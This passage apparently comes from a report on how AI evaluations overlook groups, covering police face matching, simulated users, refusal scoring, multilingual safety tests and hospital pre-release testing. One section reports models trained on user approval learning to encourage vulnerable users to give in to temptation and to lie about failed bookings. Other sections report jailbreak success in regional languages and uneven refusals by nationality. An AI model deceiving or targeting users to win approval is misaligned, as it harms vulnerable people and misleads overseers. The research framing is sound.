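The replacement algorithm, from the French company Idemia, found every true match in the laboratory's test and produced no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the test used a similar dataset, so it probably included few people from each group and few pictures as poor as those police often use. If none of 60 Black women tested produces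 a false positive, the true rate for Black women could still be as high as 5 per cent.

The Home Office planned to test the replacement in early 2026 and expected it to be in service by the end of the year. It is unclear whether police have started using it for their searches. In November the inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests the old one remained in use for at least part of the inspection.

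A new algorithm also won't prevent another reversal. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises that accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use, but leaves the police to decide on changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again want more leads, they could ask for a lower threshold.

Outside scrutiny is increasing. In audits in August 2026, the ICO found that police complied less well with data protection rules for these searches than for live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. On 4 November the government announced plans for a law specifically on police use of the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with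 powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

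## General-purpose models and the people their evaluations miss

The police search software has a single task, so its testers could decide in advance which groups to compare. Nobody can do this for language models. More than a billion people use them, in many languages, for help with anything from tax forms to rashes. Some models also work as agents, which take actions such as cancelling an order. Any test has to pick a few of these people and tasks and leave out the rest.

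Evaluations of general-purpose models can miss groups of people in new ways. In many tests, other language models play the users or score the answers. Developers also learn what to improve from people who already use their products, so they learn little about everyone else.

### Four failures in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a group accounts for 0.2 per cent of a chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot fails in 2 per cent of them. The group then adds 4 failures per 100,000 conversations to the total (0.002 × 0.02).

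Suppose the chatbot fails 2 per cent of the time for both the group and everybody else, which makes 2,000 failures per 100,000 conversations. If its developers then cut everybody else's failure rate to 0.1 per cent and the group's rate stays the same, the total drops to about 104. The overall rate has fallen by 95 per cent, but the chatbot now fails members of the group 20 times as often as it fails other people.

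Closing the gap completely would lower the overall failure rate only from 0.104 to 0.1 per cent. Testers would need more than five million conversations with each version to have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. A test of 10,000 conversations would probably include none of the group's failures.

Someone reading through every failure would now find the group's sooner, because they are 4 of 104 failures instead of 4 of 2,000. But that only helps if the test includes the group's conversations and the scorer recognises the failures in them.

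### Customers played by language models

Testing an agent with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the customer. In τ-Bench, a well-known benchmark, the simulated customer receives instructions, such as to return an item, and the agent has to talk to the customer and change the right records. The agent passes if the final database matches the reference answer and it told the customer everything required.

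Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave the customer's part to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first ran the shopping tasks five times each with simulated customers, then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o's average with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was therefore 50 per cent by design. Its success rates with Americans were:

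| Age | White speakers of standard American English | Black speakers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The simulation was almost exactly right on average for the white speakers but about 11 points too optimistic for the Black speakers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The figure for the oldest Black speakers is rough because it comes from only 22 people.

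The researchers also compared real and simulated success at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Some of the difference arises because they measured difficulty with only five runs. An agent that can do a task one time in ten will fail all five runs 59 per cent of the time, so some tasks labelled "0 per cent" would have looked easier on a second try even with the same simulated customer. But both groups did tasks from the same set, so this doesn't explain why the difference was larger for the Black speakers.

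The simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39 per cent of their turns, compared with 20 per cent for real people. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39 per cent of tasks with Black speakers and 25 per cent of those with white speakers.

It is less clear how much of this would happen in a real shop. The researchers read 45 of the failed conversations with real people and attributed 62 per cent of the failures to the user, who might have misunderstood or skipped part of the instructions, which a real customer wouldn't have. The study also can't separate the effects of dialect and race. GPT-4o is far behind current agents, so today's gap could be quite different.

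The results give developers good reason not to rely on a single model to simulate customers. On the full set of shopping tasks, changing the model that simulated the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, a difference nearly as large as the gap between dialects.

A language model may also judge the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between scorers. Without this correction, a useless judge can look good. If 98 per cent of answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything will agree with a careful human 98 per cent of the time, even if all the bad answers went to the same small group. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so 26 in 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

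### Patients who are plausible one at a time

A company that makes a mental-health chatbot might test it on patients invented by a language model. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, checked whether such patients resemble a real population. Four inexpensive models answered a standard depression questionnaire 28,800 times in all, as members of 120 demographic groups. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for treatment.

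The cases looked reasonable individually. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97 per cent of the patients with high scores had at least one. But as a group, the patients were quite unlike the adults in a large US health survey. The comparison below leaves out transgender patients because the survey has no figures for them.

| | US adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
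| At or above the treatment threshold | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| Severe depression (20 or more) | 0.6% | None of 14,400 |
| Black average minus white average | +0.33 points | −0.13 points |
| Hispanic average minus white average | +0.24 points | −0.03 points |

Neither simulated racial difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. A company that tested its chatbot on these simulated patients would include too many with moderate depression and none with severe depression. If it used them to plan services, it would also miss the greater need among Black and Hispanic adults.

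Keough's main survey figures come from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since then. Using figures from 2021 to 2023 shrinks the excess by about a point, but it remains in every group. The method may partly explain the absence of severe cases. Keough gave each model the same short description 30 times and asked for statistically likely symptoms, which is a poor way to get unusual patients. More varied descriptions might produce some severe cases, but a company would have to know to ask for them.

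### Voters and people who stay away

Some evaluations use real people, but only those who choose to take part. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine a public ranking. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, sampled 600 conversations from the site and found that 76.3 per cent were in English. They cite an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9 per cent of internet users.

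This could change which model wins. Suppose 55 per cent of voters who write in English prefer model X to model Y, but only 40 per cent of other voters do. If English-language voters cast 76.3 per cent of the votes, X wins with 51.4 per cent. If they cast 25.9 per cent, X gets 43.9 per cent and Y wins.

The sample is only indirect evidence about the ranking because it counts conversations rather than votes. Many people who write to chatbots in English speak it as a second language, so the voters may be more international than the figure suggests.

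Zahra and colleagues also examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. It has 362 questions about the Global South, including 128 about Colombia. Of the Colombian questions, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and the researchers traced them to one contributor. A developer who counted questions per region would think the benchmark's coverage much broader than it is.

People who don't use chatbots leave no conversations or votes. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey in which 66 per cent of Americans had never used ChatGPT, though the share has probably fallen since. Among American online crowdworkers, whom researchers often pay to rate models' answers, only 5 per cent had never used a chat model. A company that recruits raters from this group will hear from very few non-users.

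Zhou and colleagues surveyed 230 people, including 136 who used chat models no more than once every couple of months. These infrequent users were more than four times as likely as regular users to list physical tasks among their three most important kinds of task, and 60 per cent more likely to list caring for others. Women, people in rural areas and people without degrees were less likely to be regular users.

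In a separate set of interviews, many non-users were interested in chatbots but found new technology hard to learn. One was still waiting for a lesson a younger sister had promised.

In the model by Hashimoto and colleagues, people whom a system serves badly leave and stop supplying data. The people whom evaluations miss never supplied any, which could have much the same effect. However, the study shows only that their priorities differ. It didn't test whether models are worse at the tasks they care about, and a model that learned to plan software projects might also be good at planning a family's week.

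### Refusals that nobody scores

A bias test can include a group and still miss harm to that group if evaluators discard the relevant answers. They often discard refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request", because refusals contain little text to score.

Suppose a chatbot receives 60 requests about people in group A and 60 about people in group B. It refuses 10 of the requests about A and 40 of those about B, and a tenth of its answers about each group are biased. If a tester discards the refusals, the rate of bias is 10 per cent for both groups. If the tester keeps the refusals and counts them as unbiased, the rate is 8 per cent for A (5 of 60) and 3 per cent for B (2 of 60), so the chatbot appears to treat B better because it refuses most requests about B.

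Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real models in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. Their prompts described an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental-health condition. Some asked, for example, how the model would feel about renting the person a room, and others asked whether to help the person. Two of the three small models they tested never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 101 of 120 prompts about North Koreans and 53 of 120 about Americans.

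The researchers then ran seven automatic bias tests on the refusals, including word lists and language models acting as judges. None identified the gap. One word list appeared to detect it, but only because the software split "can't" into two pieces and "can" was on the list. The judges evaluated one answer at a time, so they couldn't detect that the model refused one group more often than the other.

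Counting refusals takes some care. In one of the two sets of prompts, Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. But 20 of the refusals contained a curly apostrophe, and a filter that matched only straight apostrophes would have missed them and put the ratio at 1.15.

These results show that an audit could miss a large gap even if its judges were right about every answer they saw. Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report refusal rates separately for each group. The results come from one small model and one pair of nationalities, so they don't show that uneven refusals are common.

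### How a patient types

Evaluators know to compare nationalities in their prompts, but they are less likely to think of people who type in lowercase as a group. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how much such details affect medical advice by changing the style of patients' messages without meaning to change the medical facts. Some changes represented patients with limited English or little experience with computers.

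Four models, including GPT-4, then advised on whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The researchers compared the advice with doctors' answers and subtracted the variation that occurs when a model answers the same message twice.

| Change to the message | Increase in patients wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 3.1 points |
| All lowercase | 4.6 points |
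| Dramatic language | 5.9 points |

Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. This can happen if mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives the right advice to 80 of 100 patients. After a change in typing, it wrongly tells four more patients to stay at home but stops sending four others to a doctor unnecessarily. It is still right about 80 patients, but the new mistakes are more dangerous than the ones they replaced. The researchers also found that, after most of the changes, models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men.

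Gourabathina told MIT News (*LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*) that developers often test models on medical exam questions and then use them for tasks "pretty far from that". Exam questions are neatly typed, so they would probably not reveal that unrelated information affects a model's treatment recommendations.

The study has some weaknesses. Software altered the messages, and real patients who type badly may differ in other ways. The language model that rewrote messages in dramatic language could have changed their meaning, though putting a message in lowercase can't do that. The models tested are also old now.

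### Languages with less text online

Language is easier to test than typing style because evaluators can choose the languages in advance. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise covering ten Asia-Pacific languages, testers got past models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a 2026 exercise with participants from 14 countries found that protection against leaks of private data was also inadequate across languages.

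*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports how Llama 3.1 8B answered 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. None of the 75 answers in English were unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were, or 9.3 per cent. If the true rate in English were also 9.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers to 75 requests would be less than one in a thousand. However, software translated the requests and another small model judged the answers, and either may have made more mistakes outside English.

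Human annotators can catch some of those mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which nine public AI institutes and offices tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts. A language model scored the answers, and people checked the scores.

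*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who controlled the test. Singapore's institute led it and built the scoring tools. Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, so Kenya's team may have had some influence over which harms the test covered. But the available records don't show that the team had any right to repeat the test, for example on a model that more Kenyans use.

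### When approval rewards harm

The groups discussed so far might go unnoticed because they send little feedback. A group can also send plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse. Chatbot companies can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and train their models to get more approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the possible effects of such training on a small model, Llama 3 8B, with simulated users.

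In one scenario, the model acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a small share rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when that share was only 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them to give in, while still treating the others appropriately.

Some invented approval rates show why training would favour this:

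| The model's strategy | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Treating the two groups differently gets the most approval. The gain is only 1.2 points, but training that keeps increasing approval can still lead to this behavior.

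Williams and colleagues then ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original. Averaging is only part of the reason, because the tests also used general prompts, which gave the model few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A larger test of the same kind would not have helped much. A test on a representative sample of users would have included some of the 2 per cent.

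The tests did not include the vulnerable users, but these users still gave feedback, and their approval counted as evidence that the model was doing well.

The harmful behaviour was also hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In a scenario about booking flights, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it began to talk users out of booking instead.

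All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. Real vulnerable people may be harder to identify, or may approve of harmful advice less reliably. The targeting still appeared when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. Training in which all users were exploitable also produced harmful behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which real people rated answers and models learned during training to mislead them about whether the answers were correct. That study makes the basic mechanism more believable, but it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots target vulnerable users.

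### Where the gaps are smaller

The same ability to adapt can help people. A chatbot can switch to Swahili, or explain a test result in plain words to someone who doesn't know the medical terms. Better training may also have closed some older gaps.

The best evidence here comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, who tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote many versions of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used precise medical terms, and others were worded like questions from someone with little medical knowledge. A language model scored how much useful information each answer left out, from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

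All five models left out more when the question suggested little medical knowledge, but by only 0.12 points on average. The choice of model mattered much more than the phrasing, with a gap of 0.79 points between the best and worst models. Casual wording alone made almost no difference to this score. Four of the five models left out less in Chinese than in English. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in 230 answers, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.3 per cent.

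This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. English and Chinese both have a great deal of text online, so the study is weak evidence about Yoruba. It also didn't cover typing errors or whether a patient needed a doctor. Repeating the study by Gourabathina and colleagues on current models would show whether they still give different advice to people who type differently.

Other evidence for smaller gaps is weaker. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes the language gap it found as what remains two years after a late-2023 study of GPT-4, following further multilingual safety training, but the two studies tested different models. Seshadri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between countries among people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded 49 per cent of the time with white Americans and 44 per cent with Kenyans and Nigerians,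 but with about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

Xu and colleagues also tried to stop models from leaving things out when adapting their answers, by telling them to keep the medical content the same for everyone and change only the wording. Claude's score improved by about 8 per cent and that of Qwen, a Chinese model, by about 6 per cent. These figures are averages over all the questions, so although the answers became more complete overall, the gap between the two kinds of question may not have shrunk. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, left out slightly more than before, so a company would need to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

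## Tests before release that would reveal these failures

Many of the failures described so far would show up in a test with the right people, enough of them, and correct reference answers. Suppose a hospital plans to have a program listen to callers describe a problem on its telephone advice line and move urgent calls to the front of the queue for a nurse. A false negative leaves an urgent call waiting, and a false positive puts a minor call ahead of others.

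### Listing the people affected

The hospital should list the groups to test before it looks at the available data, since a list based on those data will leave out anyone missing from them. An archive of old calls, for example, won't include people who gave up before anyone answered. The hospital would do better to start with the census, its interpreter bookings and the staff who answer the phones now. From these it might list people with a Somali accent, people with aphasia after a stroke and people over 80.

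The list needs to include people affected by the system, as well as its users. For example, a woman may call about her father, and if the program misunderstands her accent, he has to wait.

The test should also cover everything that happens to a call. Barocas and colleagues warn that a test of face identification will miss some failures if it uses only pictures in which a detector has already found a face. The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested only complete recordings while its phone system hung up on callers who paused for a long time, as people with aphasia often do.

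### Recruiting by group

To tell an error rate of p₁ from one of p₂, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. The constant 7.85 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. If the two rates are really equal, there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
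|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 70 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 7% | About 2,200 |

Only urgent calls count as cases when measuring false negatives, because the program can't miss an emergency in a minor call. If people with a Somali accent make 1 per cent of the urgent calls, a random sample would need about 43,000 urgent calls to include 430 of theirs. Such a large sample would measure everyone else's error rate very precisely, so about 280 calls from the group might be enough, but that still means 28,000 urgent calls in all. Recruiting 430 people from the group directly would be far cheaper, even with another 430 for comparison.

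The formula assumes the cases are independent. If each volunteer makes m calls, and the errors on one person's calls have a correlation of ρ, the hospital needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many calls. With ten calls each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many, or about 1,600 calls. But they would come from only 160 people, which may be easier to arrange.

Because the volunteers won't be having real emergencies, doctors could give each one a situation to describe in their own words. The hospital would also have to check that everyone can take part. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the speech or video samples that could have improved systems for people like them.

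### Reporting the worst group

The results should include an error rate and a confidence interval for each group, and for combinations such as women over 80 with a Somali accent. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for combinations as well as single groups, because the error rate for a group defined by one characteristic can hide failures among people who share two. Recruiters have to plan for the combinations, since 430 people with a Somali accent might include only a handful of women over 80.

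When testers compare results for many groups, some group will probably look bad by chance alone, so they should test new cases from the worst-scoring group before anyone acts on the result.

How the hospital words the results also matters. An accuracy of 96 per cent looks much like one of 98 per cent, although it means twice as many errors. Barocas and colleagues relay NIST's observation that readers are bad at noticing differences near 100 per cent. Error rates make these differences easier to see. Barocas and colleagues also point out that if two groups have error rates of 1 and 10 per cent, the rates differ by only nine percentage points, but the second group's is ten times as high. It seems best to report both the difference and the ratio.

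### Checking the reference answers

These tests are useless if the reference answers are wrong more often for one group. Barocas and colleagues say that the results of a disaggregated evaluation are meaningless when the amount or kind of mislabelling is unknown.

The test with recruited participants mostly avoids this problem because the doctors who invent the situations know which ones are urgent. But the hospital will also want to test the program on real calls. The reference answer for those calls is likely to be a nurse's judgement, which needs an independent check.

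An independent measurement could be whether the patient needed emergency treatment in the following week. The hospital should check this for calls the nurses considered minor, because checking only the urgent ones can't reveal the emergencies the nurses missed. If 1 per cent of one group's "minor" calls and 6 per cent of another's were really emergencies, the hospital would need to follow up about 210 such calls from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

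### Running the program silently

In a silent trial, the program runs on real cases where it will be used, but the staff don't see its output, so its mistakes can't affect anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery.

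| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Part of the original data, held back for testing | 0.90 |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 |
| The same kidneys, after adding age and side of the body to the model | 0.51 |
| The same kidneys, with the images saved in the original file format | 0.84 |
| Second silent trial after retraining, 711 kidneys | 0.92 |

In the first silent trial, the model did no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it marked every kidney as blocked. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were not, although the team had suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger. A larger test on the original data would not have revealed the file format problem.

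The trial was much less informative about groups of patients. Kwong and colleagues broke the second trial's results down by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode, and found that the model detected more than 90 per cent of blocked kidneys in every group that had any. They take this as support for the model's overall safety. But the 100 per cent detection rate for girls comes from only six blocked kidneys, and six out of six is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent. They give the confidence interval as 100 to 100 per cent, the same zero-width interval that Bowyer and colleagues warn about. The trial also judged the model's answers by whether the child eventually had surgery, so it would not have shown whether surgeons operated too rarely on some group.

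*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the program's output against what was wrong with the patients at that site. HealthDay reports that only 2.5 per cent of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time.

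A silent trial can't replace recruitment. If the advice line gets 2,000 urgent calls a month and 1 per cent come from people with a Somali accent, it would take almost two years to collect 430 of their calls. The trial is better for checking whether the error rates from the recruited test hold up on real phones with real patients. Nurses don't see the program's output during a silent trial, so the hospital would need a supervised pilot to find out whether they would notice and overrule its mistakes.

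### Searching for groups without labels

The hospital's list will miss some groups. Slice discovery looks for them by searching a model's results for clusters of similar cases with many errors. Early methods searched through recorded categories, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), and so could only find groups that somebody had thought to record. Newer methods work roughly as follows:

1. A neural network turns each test case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content get similar numbers.
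2. The software adds information about how the tested model did on each case.
3. A clustering algorithm groups cases that are alike in both respects.
4. The software or a person describes what the cases in each bad cluster have in common.

According to *AIA$^{2}$* (2026), the clustering uses both content and the model's behaviour because content alone ignores where the errors are, while behaviour alone groups cases that have nothing else in common. A method called Domino describes each cluster by comparing it with a large collection of candidate phrases and picking the closest match, according to *CASPER* (2026).

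*GH-ESD* (2025) instead starts from stated hypotheses. To test the hypothesis that background noise causes errors, the software scores each case from 0 to 1 for noise and checks whether errors increase with the score. The result is clearer than a cluster, but the method only tests hypotheses that someone has proposed.

There is fairly good evidence from chest X-rays that clustering can find real gaps, including the group of mostly heavy men whose enlarged hearts a model usually missed. Most methods before 2025 were designed for image classification, though, and it is less clear how well they work for speech or conversation. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a partial solution on programs that detect toxic comments. A person checks whether comments belong to a suspected group, and the software reduces the number of labels needed by selecting the comments it is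 least sure about.

A correct cluster is also hard to define. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favors clusters whose members all share one known fault, even if the method splits that fault across several clusters. In its example, a model that fails on blond men may fail on young ones and rosy-cheeked ones for different reasons. Such clusters are easier to repair, but a cluster with one member always meets this standard, and a tester with dozens of tiny clusters may not notice that most of them contain blond men.

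Slice discovery can't find a group with no cases in the test data. If the hospital's recordings don't include patients with aphasia, no cluster will reveal that the program fails them.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies to programs that predict probabilities. A program is calibrated if, among the calls to which it gives a 20 per cent chance of being urgent, 20 per cent are urgent. It is multicalibrated if this is also true within each of many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 80, and women over 80. For every group g and every prediction r,

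E[y − f(x) | x in g, f(x) = r] ≈ 0.

Here f(x) is the predicted probability for call x, y is 1 if the call was urgent and 0 if it wasn't, and E means the average.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and showed that it is achievable for any collection of large groups. The usual algorithm finds violations and patches them:

1. Sort the predictions into bands, such as 20 to 30 per cent.
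2. In each band, compare each group's average prediction with the share of its calls that were urgent.
3. If the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift the group's predictions in that band to remove it.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance, since a correction for women may have upset the one for people over 80.

The corrections must eventually stop, because a correction of size δ to a share w of all cases lowers the mean squared error by w × δ². The mean squared error of a probability starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(wδ²) corrections of that size. If each one changes the predictions for at least 1 per cent of cases by at least 10 percentage points, the limit is 10,000.

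The second step is a useful test on its own because it reveals which groups the program underestimates. The evidence for the repairs is mixed. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. The algorithms usually added little for simple neural networks on tables of data, such as census records, although they helped on mortgage applications. On images and text, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases, once from 0.07 to 0.02. But ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, was sometimes at least as good. For a program that detects toxic comments, the worst group's error was 0.060 before any recalibration, 0.043 after multicalibration and 0.032 after an ordinary method.

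Meta uses a version of multicalibration called MCGrad on hundreds of its models. Engineers list only the relevant features, such as age and country, and the software searches for badly calibrated combinations of them (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025, *MCGrad*). On 11 public datasets, it reduced an overall measure of multicalibration error by an average of 56 per cent. In live tests at Meta, it beat ordinary recalibration on 24 of 27 models. The live tests measured overall performance, so they show that the method is practical but not that neglected groups benefited. In one set of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26 per cent for the worst-affected tenth of models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data.

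Small groups are the main difficulty. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the data needed by the best known methods grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error tolerance takes about eight times as many cases. Standard methods need about 16 times as many. With limited data, the algorithm can fit the noise. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) found that a weaker version of multicalibration sometimes gave better results on new cases.

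A multicalibrated program can also be useless to a group. If 10 per cent of a group's calls are urgent and the program gives every call from that group a 10 per cent chance of being urgent, it is perfectly calibrated for the group but can't tell the emergencies from the rest. The hospital would still need to measure how many urgent calls the program misses.

### Testers from the affected groups

Testers who belong to an affected group may notice faults that others overlook. The less their findings overlap with other testers' findings, the more they add. If two teams each find 60 per cent of a program's faults, together they find 84 per cent if their findings are independent, but only 60 per cent if they find the same faults.

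In the 2025 exercise, testers got past language models' safeguards more often in Asia-Pacific languages than in English. Testers who spoke only English couldn't have judged most of those answers. But the exercise doesn't show how much of the difference came from the testers' knowledge of their own communities and how much from the language they typed in, and translated English prompts might have revealed some of the same faults.

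In other methods, designers imagine a user unlike themselves. In *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model inspects screenshots from the perspective of invented people. One of these personas, Dav, has traits common among people with low incomes, such as unreliable access to technology. The researchers compared the tool with people who used the same personas to inspect seven products, including a digital wallet and university course pages.

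The people and the tool found 65 barriers in common, such as unexplained jargon. The people found 18 that the tool missed. The tool found 32 that the people missed but later agreed were real, and it raised four false alarms. If the two had worked independently, these figures would imply that both missed about nine more barriers. The true number is probably higher, because they used similar checklists and so probably missed some of the same barriers.

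This is good evidence that different inspectors find different problems, but weaker evidence about what people with low incomes would find, because the people who confirmed the barriers were course instructors and product teams. Invented people may also differ from real ones, as simulated customers did, and inspecting screens can't measure an error rate. A more direct experiment would give testers from inside and outside an affected group the same program and number of hours, then compare the faults they found.

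### Objections to testing by group

Testing by group requires records of who belongs to which group, and misuse of those records can harm people. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want a system evaluated on their group, whatever the benefits. Recruiting testers reduces this problem because the hospital needs labels only for people who agreed to provide them, not for every caller. Facebook built a set of test videos this way, with paid actors who stated their own age and gender. However, recruitment makes more work for members of disadvantaged groups, so the hospital should pay them properly.

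The categories are open to dispute, but they don't have to be perfect to reveal a large gap. Race is a social category that varies between countries, and accents have no exact boundaries. Testers can use observable properties such as skin tone instead, but these are less informative about how a system treats people who already face discrimination. Where a social category matters, asking people how they identify seems better than guessing from their faces or voices.

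No test can show that a program works for every conceivable group. Hansen and colleagues point out that for almost any imperfect program, someone can define a group that it fails, for example by collecting all the cases it gets wrong. The hospital has to limit which groups it tests, but if it publishes the list, other people can object to what is missing.

Cost is a more serious objection. If each test call costs £20, testing six groups with 430 calls each costs £51,600. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals can afford that more easily than a single clinic can, so it makes sense for the vendor to pay for the recruited test and for each hospital to run the silent trial. A first test with 70 calls per group would find the largest gaps for £8,400.

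A rule that requires equal error rates can reward a developer for making a program worse. If the error rates are 5 per cent for one group and 10 per cent for another, the developer could meet the rule by raising the first to 10 per cent, which helps nobody. Setting a maximum error rate for every group avoids this. A limit of 10 per cent would still allow rates of 1 and 9 per cent, so a hospital should also publish the gap and ask the vendor to explain it.

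### A release rule

The hospital could release the program only if

U(g, e) ≤ L(e) for every group g and every type of error e.

L(e) is the highest rate of error e that the hospital would accept for anyone. U(g, e) is the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for group g's rate of error e, or 100 per cent if nobody has tested the group.

The rule uses the upper end so that a small sample counts against the program. With a limit of 10 per cent, the program can't pass for a group with fewer than 35 test cases, even if it makes no errors. The rule also needs a limit for each type of error. The Toronto model that marked every kidney as blocked didn't miss any blockages, so it would have passed a limit on false negatives alone.

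A longer list of groups makes it harder for a good program to pass. If each of ten groups has a 90 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten will pass only 35 per cent of the time. The remedy is to test more cases in each group rather than shorten the list.

Suppose the hospital will accept a false negative rate of up to 10 per cent, and the program meets the limit for false positives in every group tested. Each test call comes from a different volunteer, and the program runs at the threshold it will use in service.

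| Callers | Urgent test calls | Missed | Measured rate | Upper end | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local accent | 430 | 17 | 4.0% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Somali accent | 430 | 26 | 6.0% | 8.7% | Yes |
| Women over 80 with a Somali accent | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 13.7% | No |
| Aphasia | 430 | 39 | 9.1% | 12.2% | No |
| Calling through an interpreter | 0 | – | Unknown | 100% | No |

The hospital shouldn't release the program yet, even though the average error rate is about 6 per cent and every measured rate is below the limit. For older Somali women, a larger test may be enough. If the program missed 5 per cent of another 80 calls from them, the upper end of the estimated range for their error rate would fall just below 10 per cent. For callers with aphasia, the vendor probably has to improve the program and test it on new volunteers. Calls through an interpreter could go straight to a nurse until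 somebody has tested the program on them.

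## Feedback channels after release that would reveal them

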